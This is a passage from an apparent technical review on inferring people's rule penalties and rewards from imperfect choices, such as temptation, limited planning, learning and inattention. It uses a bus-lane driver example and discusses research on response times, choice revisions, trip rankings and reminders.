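Inattention can also be rational. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Hoiles and colleagues in which information has a cost and the agent decides how much to acquire before choosing. The program infers that cost along with the reward. For example, a driver might not bother to read a sign if missing it would matter little. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational people, or on telling a failure to optimise from an irrational belief.

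### Temptation

For temptation, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome of value u at a delay d is worth

u / (1 + kd)

now, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

This fits the driver who breaks a rule to save 2 minutes and later regrets it. Suppose the regret comes an hour after the violation and is as bad as losing 5 minutes, and k is 4 per hour. When he reaches the lane, he counts the saving in full but the regret as only 5/(1 + 4) = 1 minute, so he uses the lane. Twelve hours earlier, he would have discounted both almost equally because both were far off, and he would have valued keeping the rule at 4.6 minutes.

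A program that ignores discounting will infer a penalty of 1 minute from his driving. Temptation lowers the estimate here because the regret comes after the benefit. If he instead felt the regret at once and noticed the time saved only on arriving half an hour later, he would discount the saving to a third of its value and the program would infer a penalty of 15 minutes.

Evans and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they foresee their own temptation. The expected utility of an action a in state s, viewed from a delay d, is

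EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the agent expects to take there. When the agent actually acts, d is 0. A naive agent predicts a′ as if it will still discount from today's point of view, so it expects to stick to its plan. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ with d reset to 0, which is how it will really choose.

The naive driver takes the road with the bus lane, intending to stay out of the lane, then gives in and uses it. The sophisticated driver knows he would give in, so he may take a longer road to avoid the lane. The standard models handle such avoidance badly, as they do with the driver who took the train.

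Avoidance also puts limits on the size of the penalty. Suppose a sophisticated driver with k = 4 decides the evening before to take a road that is 2 minutes longer than the legal route past the lane. The regret she expects must be equivalent to at least 4.3 minutes, or the detour wouldn't be worthwhile. It must also be below 10 minutes, because with a larger penalty she could trust herself to drive past the lane. Given k, the detour therefore provides both a lower and an upper limit, whereas her choices at the lane reveal only w/(1 + k).

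In the experiments of Evans and colleagues, the temptation was a doughnut shop on the way to the vegetarian café. A naive agent takes the route past the shop and goes in, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid it. In one test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the longer walk to the café. From these choices, the program computed a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

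They compared these inferences with human judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for a single episode, knowing that the agent was well informed and had gone to the café before. The explanations they rated highest were that the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Without that background, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common in both people's explanations and the model's.

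The 54% figure has a margin of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Still, it shows that people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever they choose most often. Agreement with people is also a limited test, since observers could share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

Their model also assumes that the undiscounted value, rather than the discounted one, is the real preference, which makes the driver's penalty 5 minutes and his violation an error.

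### Plans that stop short

A driver can also break a rule because she didn't think far enough ahead. Suppose she has w = 6 and can take a legal road all the way to work. She instead turns down a road that looks shorter and finds that it ends at the bus lane. Using the lane would get her to work 2 minutes sooner than the legal road would have, but turning round would now take 8 minutes longer than using the lane, so she uses it.

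The violation saved 2 minutes compared with the best plan from the start, which made it an error, but it saved 8 minutes from the point where she entered the lane, which made it worthwhile. Her mistake was the earlier turn. A program that assumes she planned the whole trip perfectly will infer that w is below 2 minutes, whereas one that assumes she looked only one junction ahead will infer that it is below 8. With a uniform prior from 0 to 10 minutes, the mean estimates of w are 1 and 4 minutes. If both kinds of planning are equally likely beforehand, the mean is 3.4 minutes.

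*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of planner. The agent searches for a route to its goal but stops after examining a random number of states. It follows the partial plan it has found, then plans again from wherever it ends up. The agent tends to examine states that look easy to reach and close to the goal by a rough estimate of distance, but the search is noisy, so it doesn't always pick the best one.

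The observing program keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It doesn't have to work out the perfect plan for every possible goal.

The main test was a maze with gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. An agent that uses a key on the wrong door can lock itself out of the gem it wants. Eight people in a pilot study guessed the agent's goal at several points in ten such episodes. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of the planning model and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model.

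The results for accuracy are more mixed. Three quarters of the way through an episode, the planning model ranked the true goal first in 74% of the mazes, compared with 80% for a Boltzmann model that was given the whole trajectory beforehand. But the planning model gave the true goal a higher probability, typically 0.61 against 0.42. Some of the episodes in this comparison came from the same planner that the model assumes. On mazes solved by five people, the planning model got 79% right.

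A wrong model of the planner can greatly reduce accuracy. In a second task, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When the agent used a cruder estimate of distance than the program assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of such losses to behaviour so random that any observer would struggle. But in the mazes, accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the agent planned better than the program assumed.

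Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, add two more kinds of mistake. The agent sometimes carries out an action it didn't intend, and sometimes temporarily confuses its goal with a similar one, for instance by spelling "paer" instead of "pear". They point out that the length of a detour helps to tell these explanations apart. Someone who takes one step out of the house before going back for the keys may have made a slip, but someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys.

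In a larger maze experiment with 18 participants, the inferences of the model that allowed for both planning and action mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with human judgements. In one episode, an agent uses up a key on the first of two doors and can no longer reach the red gem. At this point people become confident that it wanted the red gem, and this model also gives that goal a high probability. The Boltzmann model shifts towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without keys, because it gives a low probability to an agent locking itself out of its goal. A program that made the same error about a driver would infer that she didn't care about a rule she had broken by mistake.

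The richer model did slightly worse than the noise-only models on episodes where the agent had merely slipped. One remedy is to model both kinds of error, as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) does by adding Boltzmann noise over actions to a planner with limited computation.

People also differ in how far ahead they plan. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) give each agent an unknown budget that controls how long a step-by-step planning algorithm runs, and infer the budget together with the goal. They used this to infer people's destinations from their routes and speakers' meanings from their words, and to predict chess players' next moves. Their method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill and task difficulty.

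If the driver has a short planning budget, it should also show on trips that don't involve a bus lane. If she often runs into dead ends and has to double back, the program has independent reason to attribute the violation to poor planning. If her routes are otherwise efficient, it should take the violation as stronger evidence of a low penalty. However, these studies all infer goals or predict moves, and none estimates how much an agent would give up to keep a rule.

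### Drivers who are still learning

The models so far assume that the driver's way of choosing stays the same. But a driver new to a city may still be learning how much time the lane saves, how often the police check it, or how guilty she feels after using it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone in this position. The observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards they bring. Under the paper's weaker assumption, the learner has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per choice relative to the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time.

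This is enough to find the best action. The observer can assume that the learner's last action is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the limit on the learner's total loss by at most 1. But this isn't enough to find the size of a reward. A learner who always takes the legal route has no regret whether the penalty is 3 minutes or 300, so no method can guarantee that its error per trip in estimating the penalty will shrink.

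Under their stronger assumption, the learner follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, using a reward estimate that approaches the truth. The observer can then work backwards from how often the learner has taken each action so far, as in the formula for w. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error goes to zero if the learner learns fast enough and the probability of each action doesn't become too small.

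That condition matters for rules because the limit on the error is divided by the probability of the rarest action, which makes the guarantee weakest for the rules that people take most seriously. When the lane saves 2 minutes and β = 1, this division multiplies the limit by about 8 for a penalty of 4 minutes and by about 3,000 for a penalty of 10.

If all trips count equally, early mistakes also affect the estimate for a long time. Suppose a driver's true penalty is 6 minutes, but she thinks it is 1 for her first 50 trips. With β = 1 and a saving of 2 minutes, she would use the lane about 37 times in those trips. Once she learns the true penalty, she would use it about once in the next 50. All 100 trips give an estimate of 2.5 minutes, but the last 50 alone give 5.9. Even after 1,000 trips, the estimate from the full record is only 4.9 minutes.

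Giving early trips less weight would therefore help, although it leaves less data and so a larger standard error. It also assumes that she was learning. Her penalty may really have risen after 50 trips, perhaps because she started driving a child to school, in which case the early violations were deliberate trade-offs. Learning also doesn't always make people more careful. A driver who expects cameras and gradually learns there are none will break the rule more often over time, and her early trips would make the penalty look too large.

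A newcomer may also use the lane once just to see how fast it is. What she learns is useful on later trips, so she gains more from the violation than the minutes saved that day, and a program that counts only those minutes will infer too low a penalty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann model isn't a model of exploration.

### Learning the errors from data

A designer who doesn't know why a driver makes mistakes might hope to learn the cause from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into plans, then used it to infer unknown rewards.

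Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward. One version of Shah and colleagues' method therefore also used some tasks with known rewards, and another started from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the planner could be better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained. In the bus lane case, trips on which no rule applies could serve as the tasks with known rewards, provided that the driver errs in the same way when a rule does apply.

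*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) addresses errors that a person repeats. The usual Boltzmann model treats each choice as independent, so a driver's error today does not make the same error more likely tomorrow. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, with better policies more likely, and update those probabilities as they observe the person's actions. They report that this predicted people's behaviour about as well as imitation learning did, with far less human data. Their method assumes the reward is known, so inferring a penalty would require a further step.

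Treating a habit as a series of separate decisions can make the program greatly overestimate the probability that a driver cares little about the rule. Suppose a driver uses the lane on all of her first ten trips, saving 2 minutes each time, and all penalties from 0 to 10 minutes are equally likely beforehand. If β = 1 and each trip is a separate choice, the probability that the violations are deliberate trade-offs is above 0.99. If she chose only on the first trip and then repeated the route out of habit, the other nine trips add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.67, the same as for a single violation.

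### When the assumed cause is wrong

A correct model of the cause can make errors informative, as Chan and colleagues found with short-sighted planners. A program with the wrong model can mistake real trade-offs for errors. Suppose the driver whose penalty seems to be 1 minute feels no regret and really does value the rule at 1 minute. A program built on the assumption that he discounts regret by a factor of five will put his penalty at 5 minutes, count his violations as errors and keep him out of the lane when using it would save 2 minutes. He then loses a net gain of 1 minute on each such trip.

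If his penalty on reflection really is 5 minutes and the program ignores temptation, it will use the lane and leave him 3 minutes worse off each time. That mistake is three times as bad as avoiding the lane needlessly, so the program should stay out of the lane whenever the probability of temptation is above one quarter. If the lane saved 4 minutes, the losses would be reversed, and the program should stay out only if the probability were above three quarters.

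Given these thresholds, it is reasonable to consider several causes, as Evans and colleagues do, instead of committing to the most likely one. But the probability of temptation has to be estimated from something other than the driver's choices at the lane. A detour to avoid the lane might be evidence of temptation, though a naive driver would never take one.

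## Evidence beyond the choice itself

When a driver's choices are consistent with both a deliberate trade-off and a mistake, a program can collect other evidence. It can record whether she reverses the violation when she sees it again, how long she took to decide, how she ranks her trips, and what she does after someone points out the rule. Interpreting each kind of evidence requires different assumptions about how people respond.

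### Taking a choice back

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call breaking a rule a mistake if the person would not stand by the choice after understanding how it conflicts with the rule. In their laboratory experiment, 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first saw rules for choosing between lotteries, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C". For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves, knowing that the answer could affect their pay. They accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time.

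Participants then made 33 lottery choices designed to provoke violations. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and the others 24%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

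People may change a choice just to look consistent. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered each rule in reverse, for example "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Participants accepted these reversed rules only 11% of the time, but those who did were also shown where their choices conflicted with them. A later online experiment with 500 participants tested one standard rule, independence, and its reverse. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A after both are mixed with the same third lottery.

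| Rule the choices broke | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, participants changed their choices to fit a standard rule more than twice as often as they did to fit a reversed one, so a wish to look consistent can't explain all the revisions. Online, the two rates were the same, so the revisions there are little evidence that the original choices were mistakes. Independence may be an unusually hard case, since even in the laboratory people treated conflicts with it and its reverse fairly similarly. But online participants who scored low on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to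 change their choices than to drop independence, while high scorers did each about equally often. Some people may therefore have revised their choices out of deference to a rule shown on a screen.

In a similar procedure for the bus lane, the driver would first choose a rule for her navigation app, such as "use the lane only if it saves more than 5 minutes". The app would later show her a recording of a trip on which she used the lane to save 2 minutes, next to the rule she chose. She could reverse her decision to use the lane, change the rule or keep both. The app would follow her answer the next time the same situation came up, which would give her a reason to answer carefully.

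The program should also show the driver some legal trips, to see whether she takes those back too. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't let participants revise choices that already fitted a rule, partly to avoid tiring them, so they couldn't measure how often people change their minds for no particular reason. If a driver takes back legal trips as readily as violations, then taking back a violation is little evidence that it was a mistake.

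To use her answer, the program needs the probability that she would take back an error and the probability that she would take back a deliberate trade-off. If she takes the violation back, the program multiplies the odds that it was an error by the ratio of the first probability to the second. In the earlier example of a single violation at β = 1, the probability that it was deliberate was 0.67. Suppose, very roughly, that the laboratory rates of 47% and 20% apply to drivers. That probability then falls to 0.47 if she takes the violation back and rises to 0.76 if she stands by it. With the online rates, it stays at 0.67 either way.

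Her answer also reflects what she values when she gives it. A helpful program should use those values for the driver who gives in to temptation and later regrets it. But she is no longer late while watching the recording, and may forget how much 2 minutes mattered that morning.

### How long the choice took

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this pattern to infer preferences without assuming a particular distribution for the noise. They assume that each option's value varies randomly around its average, that the person picks whichever option is worth more at that moment, and that a larger difference in value produces a faster choice.

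Their condition is easy to check by counting how often each option was chosen within each time limit. If one option was chosen at least as often as the other within every time limit, its average value is at least as high.

Suppose an app offers a driver a choice between the legal route and the lane 100 times, and the lane always saves 2 minutes. She chooses the legal route in under one second 20 times and the lane in under one second 3 times. For choices made in under two seconds, the counts are 60 and 7, and for all choices they are 90 and 10. If the legal route also has the higher count at every other time limit, her average penalty is at least 2 minutes, whatever the shape of the noise.

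The final counts alone wouldn't establish this. The earlier driver, who doesn't care about the rule on 10% of trips and has a penalty of 2.1 minutes on the rest, would produce the same counts even though her average penalty is below 2. Her response times would reveal the problem, because she picks the lane quickly on the days when she doesn't care and it is better by 2 minutes, but hesitates on the other days, when the legal route is better by only 0.1 minutes. The lane is therefore ahead at short time limits, so the condition fails and the program can't infer that her average penalty is above 2.

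It can't conclude the opposite either. That would require the lane to be ahead or level at every time limit, including the longest, so she would have to use it on at least half of all trips. The condition also doesn't distinguish errors from a penalty that really varies, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow the random part to be either misperception or a change in taste.

If the noise is symmetric, response times also show how far apart two options are in average value. When someone chooses the better option with probability p, the relevant response time is the one that a fraction (1 − p)/p of those choices do not exceed. For a driver who chooses the legal route 90% of the time, 11% of her legal choices are made within this time. A longer time means a smaller difference in value.

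A program could use this to measure w from trips with a single saving. Suppose the lane saves 2 minutes, and the relevant time for the choice between the legal route and the lane is 0.8 seconds. The program offers pairs of legal streets and finds that the relevant time is also 0.8 seconds when one street is 4 minutes faster. The legal route must therefore be better than the lane by 4 minutes, so w − 2 = 4 and w = 6. This method works even if the noise differs between the two kinds of choice, as long as it is symmetric and the link between value and response speed stays the same. Without response times, choices between legal streets could calibrate the penalty only if the noise were the same for both kinds of choice.

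*Time is knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2026) extends the approach beyond comparing averages. It characterises in general which properties of an unobserved quantity response times can reveal. One of its examples is willingness to pay, and w is a willingness to pay, measured in minutes.

Fast choices don't always reflect large differences between the options. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016) studied games in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Fast players gave more than slow ones when the best contribution for a self-interested player was below the midpoint of the range, but less when it was above. The fast players largely ignored the incentives and made more mistakes, so their larger contributions weren't a sign that they were especially generous. Similarly, a driver who uses the lane out of habit on 90% of trips, always without hesitating, would meet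 the condition for preferring the lane, so the program would put her penalty below 2 minutes even if it were 12.

It is also doubtful whether the method carries over to driving itself. Laboratory studies measure response time from the moment two options appear on a screen, but a driver may have decided long before she turns the wheel, and the timing of the turn also depends on gaps in the traffic. The theory covers single choices between two options, while steering involves a continuous series of small adjustments. A program could more sensibly measure how long she takes to tap one of two routes in a navigation app before she sets off. Even then, ten violations would provide only ten response times, which is very few for estimating how the fastest ones are distributed.

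### Ranking whole trips

Instead of revising single violations, a driver could sort her trips into good, bad and very bad ones. Preference-based Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (PBICRL), the later method of Papadimitriou and Brown, infers penalties from such groups. The program treats every trip in a better group as preferred to every trip in a worse one, so a few groups produce many comparisons. The probability that trip i ranks above trip j is

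P(i above j) = exp(βRᵢ − m) / (exp(βRᵢ − m) + exp(βRⱼ)),

where R is the average reward per step, including penalties, and m is a margin set for each pair of groups. With m = 0, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. A positive margin means that trip i has to be better by m/β just to have an even chance of ranking higher, which pushes the inferred penalty up. Treat each trip as one step and let β = 1. Without a margin, a legal trip ranks above a lane trip that saved 2 minutes with probability 0.9 if w is 4.2. With a margin of 3, the same probability requires a w of 7.2.

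Plain rankings give the order of two trips but not how far apart they are. PBICRL uses margins to represent that distance. A person also states how the gaps between groups compare. The program tries various margins, infers the penalties under each, and keeps the margins that reproduce those comparisons.

Suppose the driver ranks legal trips above lane trips, and lane trips above trips on which she ran a red light, where each violation saved 2 minutes. She says the second gap is four times the first. If the lane penalty is w and the red-light penalty is v, then v − w = 4(w − 2). A lane penalty of 3 minutes implies a red-light penalty of 7, and a lane penalty of 5 implies 17, so the ratio relates the two penalties but doesn't determine either. She could determine both by comparing one gap with a delay in minutes. For example, if she says a lane trip is worse than a legal trip by as much as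 a 3-minute delay, then w − 2 = 3, so w = 5 and v = 17.

Ranking groups of trips can also bracket the penalty when the time saved varies. If she ranks lane trips that saved 8 minutes above the legal alternative and those that saved 2 minutes below it, then by her own judgement the penalty is between 2 and 8 minutes. The 8-minute trips were deliberate trade-offs, and the 2-minute trips were mistakes.

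Papadimitriou and Brown tested PBICRL on a simulated point moving towards a goal past two forbidden regions, with true penalties of 10 and 100. From 60 demonstrations per group, PBICRL without margins correctly identified the two features that carried a penalty. Bayesian preference learning, an existing method without PBICRL's yes-or-no variables, also assigned penalties to features that should have had none. Adding margins to PBICRL brought the inferred penalties closer to the true ones.

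PBICRL was also more accurate than the method of Gaurav and colleagues on two simulated running robots that incurred a penalty beyond a certain line. Its squared error in the line's position was 0.07 and 0.20, against 70 and 103 for the older method, which tended to put the line near the robots' starting point. PBICRL ran six to seven times faster, because it doesn't have to find a new policy at every step.

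The comparison was uneven, though, because PBICRL received 100 demonstrations labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while the older method received 200 demonstrations presented as good, some of which broke the rule. The results therefore partly reflect the value of knowing which demonstrations are bad. In the tests with several penalties, the stated gaps matched the true rewards, and every demonstration came from a simulated agent. A real driver might rank a trip low because it ended in a fine, even though she would make the same choice again.

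### Pointing out the rule

A driver who often uses the lane may not care much about the rule, or may not have noticed it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of a task its own rationality coefficient, which represents how consistently the demonstrator attends to it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the trajectory and θᵢ is how much the demonstrator values it. For the bus lane, with one coefficient for time and another for the rule, this gives

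ln(p/(1 − p)) = β_time · Δ − β_rule · w.

If β_time = 1 and a driver breaks the rule on 10 of 100 trips where doing so would save 2 minutes, β_rule · w is 4.2. The driver could have a penalty of 4.2 minutes and full attention (β_rule = 1), or a penalty of 12 minutes and β_rule = 0.35. We can estimate β_time from trips with other savings, but we still get only the product of β_rule and w, so the two-savings method from earlier can't separate them.

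A reminder might show whether the driver's violations were deliberate or mistakes. Suppose someone tells her about the lane and asks her to consider the rule on her next 50 trips, and suppose this raises β_rule to 1. If the penalty w is 4.2 minutes, she will still use the lane about five times. If w is 12 minutes, she will almost certainly never use it. Zero violations in 50 trips would be strong evidence that she hadn't been paying attention to the rule before the reminder, because the probability of that result is only about 0.005 if w is 4.2.

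Merker and colleagues apply this idea to a robot arm that learns to carry a cup past a laptop and a person. The program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation from simulated demonstrators who either pursue the feature or ignore it. It treats high variation as a sign that the demonstrator neglected the feature. A language model removes features that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then names the neglected feature, for instance by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

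The program gives a neglected feature a low β coefficient in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new demonstrations, and does the reverse for the other features. Merker and colleagues chose the two values using simulated feedback rather than estimating them from the demonstrations. In simulations with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, asking about the neglected feature generally recovered the reward better than asking about random features.

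They also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Before demonstrating, participants either received no guidance, watched how the robot would currently move, or received an explanation naming the neglected feature. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with the explanation, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when participants had watched the robot.

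Most of that improvement depended on the coefficients. When the program weighted all demonstrations equally, the explanation led to a loss of 0.017, about the same as the other conditions. When it used the special coefficients in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation did change what people did, since those who received it mostly reported focusing on the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Its main benefit may be to justify using the special coefficients.

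The study doesn't test whether a reminder can separate neglect from indifference, because participants knew all four goals beforehand and received reminders of them, so nobody had the chance to be indifferent. Participants also interpreted the phrase "distance to the laptop" differently. Some took it as a request to stay as far away as possible, and others as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, which brought them closer.

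For rules, high variation is an unreliable sign of neglect. A driver who has never seen the sign may use the lane on every trip, so her violations don't vary. The program would conclude that she was using the lane on purpose and would never ask about it. Even if a reminder reduces violations, it may do so by making her feel watched.

### Choosing what to collect

| Evidence | Cost | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
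|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a violation back | A recording and some of the driver's time for each violation | Errors she recognises afterwards, including temptation and ignorance | She may want to look consistent, or forget how late she was |
| Response time | Little per choice, but many repeated choices | Whether a low violation rate hides a few strong preferences for the lane | Quick slips and habits look like strong preferences |
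| Ranked trips | Sorting the trips and judging the gaps between groups | Violations she considers worse than the legal alternative, and which rules matter more | She may judge the outcome instead of the choice |
| A reminder and new trips | New trips, and knowing which rule to mention | Inattention and ignorance | The reminder may change how much she cares, or she may misunderstand it |

Revisions and rankings both rely on the driver's judgement after the event, so a driver who overstates her respect for the rule will probably do so in both. A program that treated them as independent would count the same bias twice.

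A reminder followed by a chance to revise is more informative than either alone because each detects a different error. If the violations stop after the reminder, she probably hadn't noticed the rule. If they continue but she later takes them back, temptation is a better explanation. If they continue and she stands by them, even when she sees the legal trips alongside and could easily disown the violations, her penalty is probably lower than the time she saved.
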